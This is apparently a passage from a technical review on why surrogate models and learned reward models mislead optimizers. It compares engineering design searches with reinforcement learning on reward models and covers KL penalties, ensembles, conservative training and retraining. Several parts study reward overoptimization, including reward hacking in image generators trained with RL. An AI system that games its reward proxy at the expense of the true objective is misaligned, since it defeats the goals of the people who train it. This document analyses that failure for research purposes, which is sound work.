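Ma and Zhao tested how often accuracy misleads in practice by fitting 432 surrogates to three design tasks for which they knew the true score of every option. The options included 1,728 settings for training a model and 15,625 neural network architectures. They then compared each surrogate's R² with the shortfall of the designs it selected. In the worst of six conditions, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.54.

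A measurement that imitates the search tracked the shortfall much more closely. In each round, Ma and Zhao drew a pool of candidates, then ran the true evaluation on the one the surrogate ranked best and on one fresh candidate. They counted how often the fresh candidate was clearly better. With 120 rounds, or 240 true evaluations, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the shortfall.

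An ordinary test set can easily miss the errors that matter because they are so rare. If a surrogate badly overrates a fraction q of designs, the chance that it selects one from N candidates can be as high as N × q. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5% for 1,000 candidates, an engineer would need to test about 60,000 random designs and find none badly overrated. Alternatively, the engineer could run 59 separate searches and find that every winner is close to its prediction. Checking the shortfall is harder because the engineer also has to know whether the pool contained something better. Ma and Zhao prove that the number of true evaluations this requires grows in proportion to N, however the engineer designs the check.

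This also suggests how much data a longer search needs. To keep the chance of a bad selection constant, q has to fall in inverse proportion to N. On the optimistic assumption that q falls in inverse proportion to the size of the training set, doubling the candidates requires doubling the data. The recommendation of Aouad and colleagues leads to the same proportion by different reasoning.

### Measuring error outside the training data

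A natural improvement is to test the surrogate on designs better than any in its training data, since a successful search should end up there. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, tried this on five tasks from Design-Bench, a set of standard problems in the field. They trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each and measured their errors on high-scoring designs left out of training. They then ran a search on each surrogate and ranked the 40 results by true performance.

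They also tested a measure based on how the surrogate ranks designs. It is the share of the surrogate's top k designs that are also in the true top k, averaged over all k. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the quality of the final designs. A positive value means that surrogates that did better on that measure tended to lead to better designs.

| Task | Lower squared error | Better ordering |
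|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot shape) | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty (robot shape) | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA) | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF-Bind-10 (DNA) | −0.57 | −0.09 |

A surrogate's squared error did not usefully predict how good its designs would be. With 40 independent results, a correlation would have to be larger than about 0.31 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The correlation with squared error exceeds that threshold only on TF-Bind-10, where the more accurate surrogates led to worse designs. How well a surrogate ordered designs was a better guide on every task, but that correlation exceeds the threshold on only two. The true threshold is higher, because eight copies of the same kind of surrogate are not independent.

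The setup may make accuracy look less useful than it is. Tan and colleagues evaluated 128 designs from each search and counted only the best, which removes many of the surrogate's mistakes, as the shortlists in section 5 do. The held-out designs were also all good, so a surrogate can predict them well and still score a terrible design even higher.

How well a surrogate orders designs also does not measure the gap. If a surrogate predicts exactly twice the true score, it ranks every design perfectly and the search finds the best one, but the gap equals that design's true score. Better ordering reduces the shortfall but does not close the gap.

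Tan and colleagues then trained surrogates to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. The better of their two ranking methods had an average rank of 2.2 among 22 approaches, compared with 5.9 for the best existing approach. On the Ant task, however, most of the improvement over ordinary gradient ascent must come from something other than the ranking objective, such as how the method builds the training lists or sets up the search. The full method scored 0.949 on that task and ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.273, but using the same ranking objective with gradient ascent raised its score only to 0.280.

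### When is a fixed dataset enough?

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* what a surrogate must get right for a search to succeed without new evaluations. They start from earlier proofs that good average accuracy isn't enough, even for problems that are easy to optimize when the true function is known.

One such problem is maximum coverage, which means choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. A surrogate can learn to predict the coverage of almost any choice accurately. But for some versions of the problem, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best coverage from a dataset of practical size (one that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size). A similar proof applies to convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and usually easy to minimize. When their values lie between 0 and 1, no algorithm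 can guarantee getting closer than about 0.5 to the minimum from such a dataset.

These functions depend on a hidden division of the variables into groups. The division barely affects most designs, so the data don't reveal it, but it determines which design is best. More data of the same kind improve the surrogate for most designs, but not for those near the best one.

Qian and colleagues then prove that a surrogate only has to be accurate at the designs the optimizer actually evaluates. For maximum coverage and related problems, they consider the greedy algorithm, which adds whichever set helps most according to the surrogate. If every prediction along the way is within a fraction β of the truth, the final choice is guaranteed to reach a certain share of the best possible result. Their formula gives these values:

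| Largest error along the path, β | Guarantee after 10 choices | Guarantee after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 5% | 42% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

These are worst cases, and a typical search would do better. Still, they show that a surrogate accurate enough for a short search may be too inaccurate for a long one, because each wrong choice affects all the later ones. Qian and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for local search, which repeatedly adds or removes one element. With 100 elements, an error of 1% lowers the guarantee from 33% to 14%. For gradient descent on convex functions, they show that accurate gradients along the path are enough. This fits the derivation in section 2, where the gap grows with the slope of the error.

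The condition is hard to use as a test. The path depends on the surrogate, so an engineer can't know in advance where the surrogate must be accurate, and checking afterwards means running the true evaluation on every design the search considered. The condition also assumes a limit on the gap, because if every prediction on the path is within 10% of the truth, the gap can't exceed 10% of the true score. The theorems don't give the amount of data needed to meet the condition. The earlier proof implies that, for the hard versions of maximum coverage, no dataset of practical size is enough to meet it with a small enough error.

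Qian and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result for searches that only have to match the best design in a random sample, rather than the best of all designs. For these searches, being able to learn accurate predictions for most designs is enough. More data should therefore help best-of-n sampling from a source similar to the training data more reliably than it helps a search that can consider any design.

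### More simulations in engineering

Good evidence shows that training on more simulations reduces held-out error. In *Label-Efficient Generative Inverse Design and Design-Rule Discovery in Freeform Topological Photonics* (2026), a network predicts the band gap of a patterned optical material. Its average test error fell from 3.2 to 1.8 meV as the training set grew from 417 to 1,666 simulations. If all errors shrank in the same proportion and followed the normal model, the gap between predicted and true performance would fall by between 44% and 68%. It would fall by 44% if the candidates were equally good, because the gap is then proportional to the error, and by 68% if their true performance varied much more than the errors, because the gap is then proportional to the error's variance.

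More training data may reduce a surrogate's worst errors more slowly than its average error. *Harnessing Selective State Space Models to Enhance Semianalytical Design* (2026) describes a metasurface surrogate fine-tuned on 270, 540 or 1,080 full simulations. The average error was small with 270 simulations and fell steadily as more were added. At the two smaller sizes, a few unusual designs in sparsely sampled regions had the largest errors, and random samples rarely included similar designs. A search that reached one of those regions would benefit less from added data than the drop in average error suggests.

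Uncertainty estimates don't fully reveal the problem either. In *When Candidate Pools Miss Active Constraints* (2026), a surrogate for electromagnetic coils reached an R² of 0.9996 with only 200 training examples. The true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction 91% of the time, compared with about 95% for well-calibrated normal errors. The paper cautions that these test results don't guarantee the surrogate's accuracy at the boundary of the design space or at the optimum.

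Surrogates trained on millions of examples can still rank the top designs differently. *CHORD* (2026) trained a surrogate on 5.09 million examples for stellarators, which are fusion devices that confine hot plasma with twisted magnetic fields. The researchers then trained three alternatives on the same data, including one with a deeper network, which didn't improve held-out accuracy. When all four ranked the same pool of candidates, they agreed on which designs were feasible and on the best field quality available, but their rankings differed near the limit of their accuracy. The mean score of the top 50 shifted by up to 0.15.

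By comparison, 400 designs were enough for the car surrogate of Leibovici and colleagues. How many examples are enough depends on how complicated the problem is and how close the final candidates are in performance.

Tuning a larger network didn't close the gap in *EngiBench* (2025), a collection of engineering design problems. To model an electronic circuit, the researchers searched for the best network settings, ended up with the largest size they allowed, and averaged several networks. They then used this surrogate to search for circuits with good DC gain and low voltage ripple. In all ten runs, the surrogate's predictions differed systematically from the re-simulated results. The statistical test shows that the difference is real but doesn't measure how much it would matter to an engineer.

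Test accuracy can also be high when the test labels are themselves inaccurate. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026) describes a surrogate for building design trained on 10,001 examples whose labels came from an earlier surrogate. The new surrogate reproduced the earlier one's outputs with an R² of at least 0.96 on about 200,000 designs that optimizers had visited while using the earlier one. Its predictions were poor for two of the three outputs when compared with 17,309 results from the building simulator. One of these two outputs never exceeded about 1,500 kelvin-hours a year in the training examples but reached 15,000 in the simulator's runs. Training on ten times as many labels from the earlier surrogate would not have fixed these errors.

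Measuring directly how data affect the gap requires training surrogates on several dataset sizes, running the same search on each surrogate and re-simulating every result. Most studies that vary the dataset report only part of this. In *A Methodology for Effective Surrogate Learning in Complex Optimization* (2026), a particle swarm found better solutions on all three test problems as the surrogate's training set grew, but it remained slightly less precise than a swarm that used the full evaluation throughout. More data thus brought the solutions closer to those found with the full evaluation, but the gap between predicted and true performance could have grown or shrunk.

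Kundu, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse design of drying-induced assembly of multicomponent colloidal-particle films using surrogate models*, found that a small number of simulations was enough for both prediction and optimization. They were designing films that form as a suspension of particles dries, and their polynomial surrogates used between 7 and 729 simulations. The problem had only three variables, which helps a lot because the data needed to cover a design space grows quickly with the number of dimensions (section 4).

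*Algebraic Language Models for Inverse Design of Metamaterials via Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports a much steeper effect for a model that proposes a structure directly from a desired mechanical response. The model missed the target response by 3.3% when trained on all 23,534 examples, and by 11.5% to 38.8% when trained on between 10% and 75% of them. Adding the last quarter of the data therefore reduced the error by more than two thirds. That reduction is suspiciously large for a one-third increase in data, and the comparison uses a single target, so chance may explain much of it.

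Choosing training examples carefully can matter as much as adding more, though it doesn't always help. *Physics Enhanced Deep Surrogates for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation* (2025) compares surrogates for designing materials with a chosen thermal conductivity. Active learning, which picks new training simulations where the surrogate is least certain, cut the average design error of a physics-based network from 8.4% to 4.0%, but raised that of a Gaussian process from 7.4% to 9.0%. A search that used the solver instead of a surrogate still had an error of 2.4%, so even a perfect surrogate would probably not have brought the error to zero.

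Engineers can also reduce the average compute per simulation by mixing coarse and fine simulations. In *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026), training airfoil surrogates on such a mixture reduced the compute needed to reach an average error of 2% by a factor of about 2.4. The errors in lift and drag also improved. The accelerator study in section 3 suggests that the saved compute would reduce the gap most if engineers used it to run simulations in regions that the search is likely to reach.

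## Which remedies change the growth of the gap, and which only stop the search earlier?

More data and better networks improve a surrogate before the search begins. Developers can also penalize designs far from the training data, train the surrogate to make conservative predictions, or run the true evaluation during the search. All of these can prevent a bad final design, but some do so only by ending the search sooner, which developers could do without them.

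A remedy changes the curve of true performance against optimization pressure if it gives higher true performance at the same pressure, or a higher peak. Otherwise it acts as a stopping rule, and the search stops at a different point on the same curve. A good stopping rule is still valuable because engineers rarely know where the peak is, but it can't give higher true performance than that peak.

In the one-variable example from section 2, true performance peaks at 2.5 when x = 5. No remedy can change the true score at any x, so a remedy can only change where the search stops. With more variables, a remedy can also change the search's direction. In section 2's example with perpendicular gradients, each unit of distance travelled along the surrogate's gradient raises true performance by 0.89 and widens the gap by 0.22. Taking fewer steps changes neither rate, but halving the error's slope changes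 them to 0.97 and 0.06.

A remedy can shrink the gap and still fail this test. The Bayesian correction in section 2, for example, removes the average gap, but the search still returns the same design.

### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract from the proxy's score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Gao and colleagues varied the size of this penalty for a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the true score was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty made the true score level off earlier, as stopping the run early would have.

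In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the true score, so it made the gap larger. Theory predicts the higher proxy score. All policies at the same KL divergence receive the same penalty, so the one that maximizes the penalized score must also have the highest proxy score.

When a penalty acts as a stopping rule, making it too strong lowers the true score less than making it too weak, because section 6's reinforcement learning formula gives a higher true score at half the best distance than at twice that distance.

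Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their runs without a penalty were still partly restrained, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slows the growth of KL divergence from the starting policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues don't know why. Restraining the size of each update may work differently from restraining the total distance, but they tested only one combination of policy and proxy sizes.

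### Confidence constraints

A constraint forbids some designs altogether. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* tests one on a small glider that has to land softly in as short a distance as possible. The constraint requires NeuralFoil's confidence to be at least 0.6 along the planned flight. As with the airfoils in section 3, NeuralFoil is the surrogate and XFOIL's results are treated as the true performance.

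| | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted landing cost (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| Average confidence | 0.97 | Nearly 0 |
| Median NeuralFoil error, where XFOIL gave an answer | 3.5% | 13% |

The unconstrained wing looks 17% better, but nobody knows its true performance because XFOIL failed to produce an answer at 92% of the conditions near the flight path. The wing's upper surface also crosses its lower surface, so nobody could build it. The 13% error comes only from the few conditions that XFOIL could handle, so it may understate the true error.

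The constrained method's results held up in XFOIL. In the study's main comparison, its landing designs from three starting airfoils had an average cost of 184 when XFOIL replaced the network. That is close to the 192 predicted here, although the study doesn't give the XFOIL cost of this wing.

The constraint prevented a useless design, but the comparison doesn't show whether it changed the curve. The unconstrained search must have passed through some reasonable wings before the surrogate's confidence collapsed. If the best of them was as good as the constrained wing, stopping early would have worked equally well. A constraint can do better in principle, because a search that reaches the edge of the allowed region can continue along it. To find out whether it did better here, the researchers would have to run XFOIL on the wings from earlier in the unconstrained search.

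The evidence is better for the boundary loss in section 5, because it greatly reduced the true error on one task with the same number of simulator checks. Neither method guarantees a small gap inside the allowed region, and the 9% gap for airfoils in section 3 arose under a confidence limit of 0.90.

### Training a surrogate against its own mistakes

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the surrogate itself pessimistic about unfamiliar designs. During training, they start from designs in the dataset and take 50 gradient steps towards higher predictions. The designs they reach are the kind that a search would find, so the predictions there are likely to be too high. The network then learns to minimize

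½ × average squared error + α × (average prediction for the climbed designs − average prediction for the dataset)

The first term fits the data, and the second lowers predictions where a search would go while keeping predictions for the dataset from falling too. The constant α sets the strength of the second term. Training repeats the climb as the network changes, because after one error is corrected, the search may climb toward another. The final search starts from the best design in the dataset and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region covered in training.

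A straight-line surrogate shows when this changes the curve. Its slope is the same everywhere, so all the climbed designs have moved by the same amount, which is the slope times the step size times the number of steps. If we hold those designs fixed and set the derivative of the training loss to zero, the slope in each independent direction of the data becomes

ordinary slope × v/(v + c)

Here v is the variance of the training designs in that direction, and c is the product of α, the step size and the number of steps. If the training designs vary equally in every direction, all the slopes shrink by the same factor. The search then follows the same path more slowly, so the pessimism has the same effect as stopping the search earlier.

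If the variances differ, pessimistic training changes the direction of the search. Suppose the training designs have a variance of 1 in one variable and 0.01 in another, the ordinary surrogate estimates a slope of 1 for both, and c is 0.1. The pessimistic slopes are 0.91 and 0.09, so the search moves almost entirely along the first variable, where there is more evidence. If the second slope was purely an error, true performance now rises by 0.995 per unit of distance instead of 0.71. If the second slope was real, it rises by 1.09 instead of 1.41. The same training therefore makes true performance rise faster in one case and slower in the other, and the surrogate can't be used to determine which case applies.

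Trabucco and colleagues report that their method was the best on four of seven design tasks and outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16 overall. They also found that the number of search steps made little difference. This may mean that true performance no longer falls as the search continues, or that the search has stopped moving because the pessimistic surrogate predicts no further improvement.

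### The cost of excess caution

If α is too large, the surrogate predicts low values for every design outside the dataset, and the search never leaves the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α during training so that the average prediction for the climbed designs exceeds the average for the dataset by no more than a set limit. They use one limit for all tasks with continuous variables and another for all discrete tasks.

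Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROMO* that how much a cautious surrogate hinders a search depends on where the search starts. A search from the best design in the dataset loses little, because at worst it misses some further improvement. But engineers can't always start there. A boiler operator, for example, can't choose the temperature of the incoming air, and the best recorded settings may come from a day with different weather. The search then has to start from a mediocre design that matches today's conditions, and the path to a good one may lead through unfamiliar designs. A surrogate that lowers its predictions for all unfamiliar designs can keep the search near its starting point, even if the best design resembles the training data.

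ROMO is designed to make predictions more reliable across the whole range instead of simply lowering them. For each design, it retrieves similar examples from the dataset and gives a network a weighted average of them and their scores. A second network learns from the first and supplies the gradients for the search. Chen and colleagues report better results than existing methods when some variables are fixed. Their argument also means that a benchmark will underestimate the harm pessimism does if every search starts from the best known design.

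### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of surrogates, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. Developers can average the surrogates' predictions, use the lowest one, or subtract a multiple of the disagreement between them from the average. All three methods rely on the surrogates making different mistakes.

In the Gaussian example from section 2, the variance of the surrogate's error is 0.25. Suppose half of this variance comes from errors that all surrogates share and half from errors specific to each one. Averaging five surrogates cuts the specific half to a fifth of its size, leaving a total variance of 0.15. With 1,000 candidates, the gap falls from 0.72 to 0.45 and the true score rises from 2.90 to 3.02, so averaging changes how the gap grows. Averaging more surrogates can't bring this gap below 0.38, because the shared errors remain.

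Using the lowest of the five predictions reduces the gap to about 0.1, but the true score is 2.99, slightly lower than with the average. Most of the reduction comes from lowering the predictions for all candidates, which doesn't help distinguish better candidates from worse ones. The lowest of several predictions is also noisier than their average.

Rare large errors are a better reason to use the lowest prediction. Suppose each surrogate also adds 10 points to one design in 1,000, chosen independently for each surrogate. With an average of five surrogates, about five designs in 1,000 get 2 extra points, and a search of 1,000 candidates still returns one of them more than a third of the time. The lowest prediction is affected only if all five surrogates add the 10 points to the same design, which almost never happens.

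An ensemble doesn't help if its surrogates all overrate the same designs, as copies of section 2's straight-line surrogate would, because their agreement will look like confidence. Surrogates trained on the same data with the same architecture probably share many such errors, so an ensemble protects better against errors caused by randomness in training than against those caused by gaps in the data. Only new true evaluations can fill those gaps.

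### How much could repeated retraining gain?

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. Suppose a policy moves a total distance d, measured as the square root of KL divergence, in k equal rounds. At the start of each round, developers collect labels for the current policy's answers and train a new proxy. If each round follows the same curve as the first, it adds

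(d/k) × (a − b·log(d/k))

to the true score. Adding up k rounds gives

d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

The first part is the true score with a single proxy, so retraining adds b·d·log k. With the invented values from section 6, a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single proxy reaches its peak true score of 1.8 at 20 nats. At the same distance, the formula gives 3.0 for two rounds and 4.3 for four. With k rounds, the peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the distance d, because each round can go as far as its own turning point.

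By this formula, retraining changes the curve more than any other remedy here. But this is a projection, since Gao and colleagues did not run a search with several rounds, and it depends on two main assumptions. The first is that a and b stay the same, so each new proxy must score the improved answers as accurately as the first proxy scored the original ones. This may become harder as the answers improve and differ less, as happened with the accelerator designs in section 3. The second is that every round provides enough new labels.

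The other assumption is that distances add up across rounds. This is reasonable if the policy keeps moving in the same direction, because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps in a single run. If a new proxy sends the policy in a different direction, the total distance from the start will be less than the sum of the distances from each round.

The formula must also fail for very short rounds. It predicts unlimited gains as k increases, but only because of the infinite starting slope noted in section 6. Gao and colleagues expect there is a minimum useful distance per round, but they don't know what it is.

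Even under these assumptions, retraining removes only part of the gap. If the predicted score is c·d for some constant c, as in section 6, then

gap = (c − a)·d + b·d·log(d/k)

More rounds reduce the second term but not the first, which is the regressional effect.

The projected gain is much larger than we would expect from the law of Aouad and colleagues in section 7. Under that law, ten times as many comparisons raise the achievable true score by only about 10%. The two are compatible because the law assumes that developers choose comparisons without knowing which answers are good, whereas retraining collects labels for answers that an earlier proxy has already helped to improve.

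### Five rounds of retraining for gravitational-wave detectors

*Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) applies repeated retraining to a difficult engineering problem. The detectors are grids of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that measure tiny distortions of space. A design's sensitivity is the smallest distortion it can detect, averaged over frequencies from 1 Hz to 10 kHz, so lower is better. The light must also be too weak to damage any component. Changing one mirror's reflectivity can change the sensitivity by several orders of magnitude.

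The researchers trained a network on a million random designs, fewer than 5% of which met the power limits. They then used its gradients to optimize 200,000 designs for 16,384 steps each. They saved the designs at five points in every search, ran the simulator on all of them, added the results to the training data and retrained the network. They did this for five rounds.

The first network already led to valid designs that were far better than any it had trained on. The true sensitivity of the final designs then improved after every round. Each search had the same number of steps, so when we measure pressure in steps, retraining changes the growth of the gap rather than only stopping the search earlier.

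The researchers also compared their method with a search that used the simulator alone for five days:

| Adjustable parameters | Best sensitivity, simulator only | Best sensitivity, retrained surrogate | Simulator runs, simulator only | Simulator runs, retrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 561 million | 6.6 million |
| 85 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 189 million | 6.6 million |
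| 169 | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.9 × 10⁻²⁴ | 95 million | 6.6 million |

For the smallest detector, the simulator-only search found a design nearly five times as sensitive as the surrogate's best, though it used 85 times as many runs. For the two larger detectors, the surrogate's best design was more than 200 times as sensitive as the one from the simulator-only search. The simulator can't supply gradients directly, so that search had to estimate them by changing one parameter at a time, which took 170 simulations per step for the largest detector. The comparison favours the surrogate in one respect, because its best design comes from millions of simulated candidates, while the simulator-only search refined only 256.

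These results support the direction of the effect that Gao and colleagues' formula predicts, but they don't test its log k term. The formula divides one search into k shorter stages, whereas each round here was a full-length search. Every round also added about a million training examples, and some of the improvement might have come from the extra data alone. A control that added the same number of random designs would separate the effect of more data from the effect of which designs were chosen. The accelerator study in section 3 suggests that the choice of designs matters.

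The paper reports the improvement in true sensitivity but not how retraining changes the gap, although the study produced the data needed to measure this. The simulator evaluated designs saved at steps 6, 48, 337, 2,352 and 16,384 of each search. Comparing those results with the network's predictions would give a curve of the gap against search steps for each of the five rounds.

### Checking every step against the truth

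The search can test every step the surrogate suggests, whereas retraining lets it run for thousands of steps between checks. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, 2026) compares two ways of adding a surrogate to a search that already uses true evaluations. The base method estimates the gradient by changing each of the n variables slightly, which takes n + 1 evaluations, and then takes a step.

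In the first version, the surrogate proposes extra steps after each ordinary one. The search evaluates each proposal and keeps it only if the true result improves by a set amount. Each proposal takes one evaluation, but with n variables, an accepted one can save the n + 1 evaluations that another gradient would have taken. With 16 variables, the proposals can therefore reduce the total number of evaluations if the search accepts more than about one in 17.

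In the second version, the surrogate's gradient replaces the estimated one. The search still tests each step on the true function and returns to the ordinary gradient after repeated failures. Bian and Xie ran both versions on 117 problems, built from 13 mathematical functions with 4, 8 or 16 variables and three starting points. They counted how many problems each method solved to three levels of accuracy, defined as a share of the largest improvement that any method achieved:

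| Method | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 109 | 93 | 67 |
| Base method, surrogate proposes steps | 113 | 100 | 84 |
| Base method, surrogate replaces the gradient | 110 | 100 | 65 |
| Trust-region solver | 113 | 102 | 88 |
| Trust-region solver, surrogate proposes steps | 113 | 103 | 86 |
| Py-BOBYQA, a published solver | 117 | 116 | 103 |

All the methods had the same limit on true evaluations, so using the surrogate to propose steps changes the base method's curve. The version that replaced the gradient with the surrogate's solved fewer problems than the base method only at the highest accuracy. The difference there was two problems, which is small, especially since the 117 problems come from only 13 functions. The stronger evidence against replacement is that no step based on a surrogate gradient passed the true check in any run. This also makes it hard to attribute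 the seven extra problems this version solved at the middle accuracy to the surrogate's gradients.

Bian and Xie also tested a compromise that blends the surrogate's gradient with the estimated one. It solved 74 problems at the highest accuracy, compared with 99 for the version that only proposes steps and 68 for the base method. These counts use an easier target, set without the published solver. Only about a third of the blended steps succeeded.

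Errors in the surrogate's slope seem to be the main difficulty, as the gradient derivation in section 2 suggests. The surrogate normally learns from the function's values and estimated gradients. When Bian and Xie trained it on values alone, the share of its proposals that passed the true check fell from 70% to 15%, and the number of problems solved at the highest accuracy fell from 84 to 66.

Using the surrogate only near its training data reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. In a separate test, the worst gradient error fell from 157% of the typical gradient to 5.5% as the radius covered by the training points shrank from 3.2 to 0.01, but it hardly fell over the smallest radii. Near an optimum the true gradient approaches zero, so even a small remaining error can point the search the wrong way. A distance limit can't prevent this, but a check against the true objective can reject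 the bad step.

The trust-region solver gained nothing from the same surrogate because it already fits a simple curved model to its past evaluations. The benefit of a surrogate thus depends on how much room for improvement the existing solver leaves, and using a better solver helped more than adding a surrogate to a weak one.

Checks of true performance also have to be reliable. When Bian and Xie added 1% random noise to each evaluation, the surrogate helped in 15% of cases, compared with 70% without noise. The proposals became somewhat less accurate, but the main problem was that the base method treated noise as failure and stopped early, so the surrogate had few chances to make proposals. The same thing happened in a simulation of company inventory, where random demand changed the measured cost by about 1.6% from run to run. Repairing the acceptance test there reduced the cost by 10.40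 units from about 222, while the surrogate did not reduce it at all.

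## Do engineering surrogates and reward models follow the same curve?

If engineering surrogates followed the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted for reward models, an engineer could estimate the coefficients a and b from a few solver runs early in a search and forecast when true performance would start to fall. The curves are functions of KL divergence, so the first step is to rewrite them in terms of the number of candidates and optimization steps.

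### Converting the formulas to candidates and steps

If the proxy's score rises as c·d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-n gap from section 6 is

gap = (c − a)·d + b·d²

The first term grows roughly like √log n and the second like log n. The second overtakes the first at d = (c − a)/b. In section 6's example, with a = 1, b = 0.2 and c = 1.25, this happens at only 12 candidates.

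The formula also implies that, in any units, the gap at the turning point is at least half of the predicted gain if the proxy's score starts out rising at least as fast as the true score. At the turning point, d = a/(2b), the true score is half of a·d and the predicted score is c·d, and the condition on the starting slopes means that c is at least a. An engineer could check this rule without knowing the KL divergence.

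For reinforcement learning, the same assumption gives

gap = (c − a)·d + b·d·log d

In the runs of Gao and colleagues, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the gap grows somewhat faster than the number of steps. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 1.25, and a run reaches d = 2 after 100 steps (all invented values):

| Steps | KL (nats) | Predicted score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
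| 100 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 16 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 64 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 800 | 256 | 20.0 | −1.7 | 21.7 |

Each doubling of the steps multiplies the gap by 2.5 to 3.1. In the best-of-n example, doubling the candidates from 1,000 to 2,000 widens the gap by only 10%.

These growth rates depend on the straight line c·d, which Gao and colleagues found inadequate for prediction (section 6). But at high KL, the proxy scores for both methods seemed to become roughly linear in d, so the conversion probably describes late growth more reliably than it forecasts growth from early data.

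Gao and colleagues also tried a more general formula for reinforcement learning:

R = d(a − b·d^γ)

With γ = 1, this is the best-of-n formula. As γ approaches zero, it approaches the reinforcement learning formula, once a and b are adjusted to match. The best fits had small values of γ. The two curves therefore belong to one family, and the curve for an engineering search could belong to it too, with its own γ.

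The value of γ seems to depend on the search method as well as the surrogate. Khalaf and colleagues compared the idealized target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of candidates. When they expressed scores as percentiles and matched the average score, the two differed by less than 0.01 nats. But in practice PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, so much of its movement away from the initial policy was probably unnecessary for raising the proxy score. A swarm, a genetic algorithm and a gradient search might also need separate curves, even with the same surrogate.

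### What blocks a direct transfer

As section 1 noted, KL divergence doesn't suit a search that returns a single design. The radio surface in section 3 has 2⁴⁵ possible tiles. If the starting distribution gives every tile the same probability, a search that always returns the same tile has a KL divergence of 45 × log 2, or about 31 nats. The divergence is the same whether the tile is good or bad, and whether the search ran for one iteration or 30. For continuous variables, such as the length of a car, the divergence is infinite.

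Generative models are a partial exception. A model that writes molecules or DNA one symbol at a time assigns each output an exact probability, as a chatbot does, so researchers can estimate its KL divergence. This is harder for diffusion models, which turn noise into an image or shape over many steps. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that their KL divergence has no closed form, so researchers add up the divergences at each step to get an upper bound. Two models with the same upper bound may have different actual divergences.

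The number of candidates is easier to compare between the two fields when a search screens a fixed library. Picking at random from the top fraction f of a library has a KL divergence of log(1/f) from picking at random from the whole library. The smallest CB2 receptor screen in section 5 tested 34 of 7 million molecules, so it applied at most 12.2 nats of selection on the docking score. The largest tested 290 of 2.6 billion, or at most 16.0 nats. The true figures are lower if the researchers chose some molecules from further down the ranking. Both limits are above the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n, but the hit rates in section 5 come from too few tests to show the shape of the curve.

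Most design searches are adaptive, though, and for the reasons in section 2 their candidate counts don't convert to KL in this way.

Step counts don't convert any better, even between similar experiments. Two studies used reinforcement learning to train image generators on a version of the Human Preference Score, a network that predicts which images people will prefer. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the score kept rising but image quality collapsed around step 160, with severely oversaturated colours. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the collapse came shortly after step 1,200. The studies used different image generators and training settings, which evidently made the collapse come more than seven times later in the second study.

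Physical limits also change the shape of the curve. Both formulas let the true score fall without limit, but a radio surface can only transmit between 0% and 100% of a signal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted and true distances from the target must both stay within that range, so the gap between them can't exceed 1, and the prediction can't improve further once the predicted distance reaches 0. A formula without limits can still fit part of such a curve. For example, Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates, which must stay between 0% and 100%.

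People's judgements are noisy, while a solver with fixed settings normally returns the same drag each time. This difference matters more for chatbots in use than for the controlled experiments, because a gold reward model also gives the same answer the same score every time. Aouad and colleagues added noise only to the labels that trained their proxies, changing 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Their law for the amount of data still fitted well, but they leave tests with human preferences to future work. These experiments don't show how noise in the ground truth would change a measured curve.

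The size of the gap also depends on how the scores are calibrated (section 1). Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The gap is present everywhere, but the proxy still ranks every output correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Subtracting the gap at the start of the search removes the constant. Dividing the result by the predicted gain also removes the units, if the predicted and true scores use the same ones.

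### Trying percentiles as a common unit

Optimization pressure can be measured, as suggested in Section 1, by the percentile of the selected design's surrogate score among the scores of random designs. For example, a design at the 99.9th percentile reflects about as much pressure as picking the best of 1,000 random designs.

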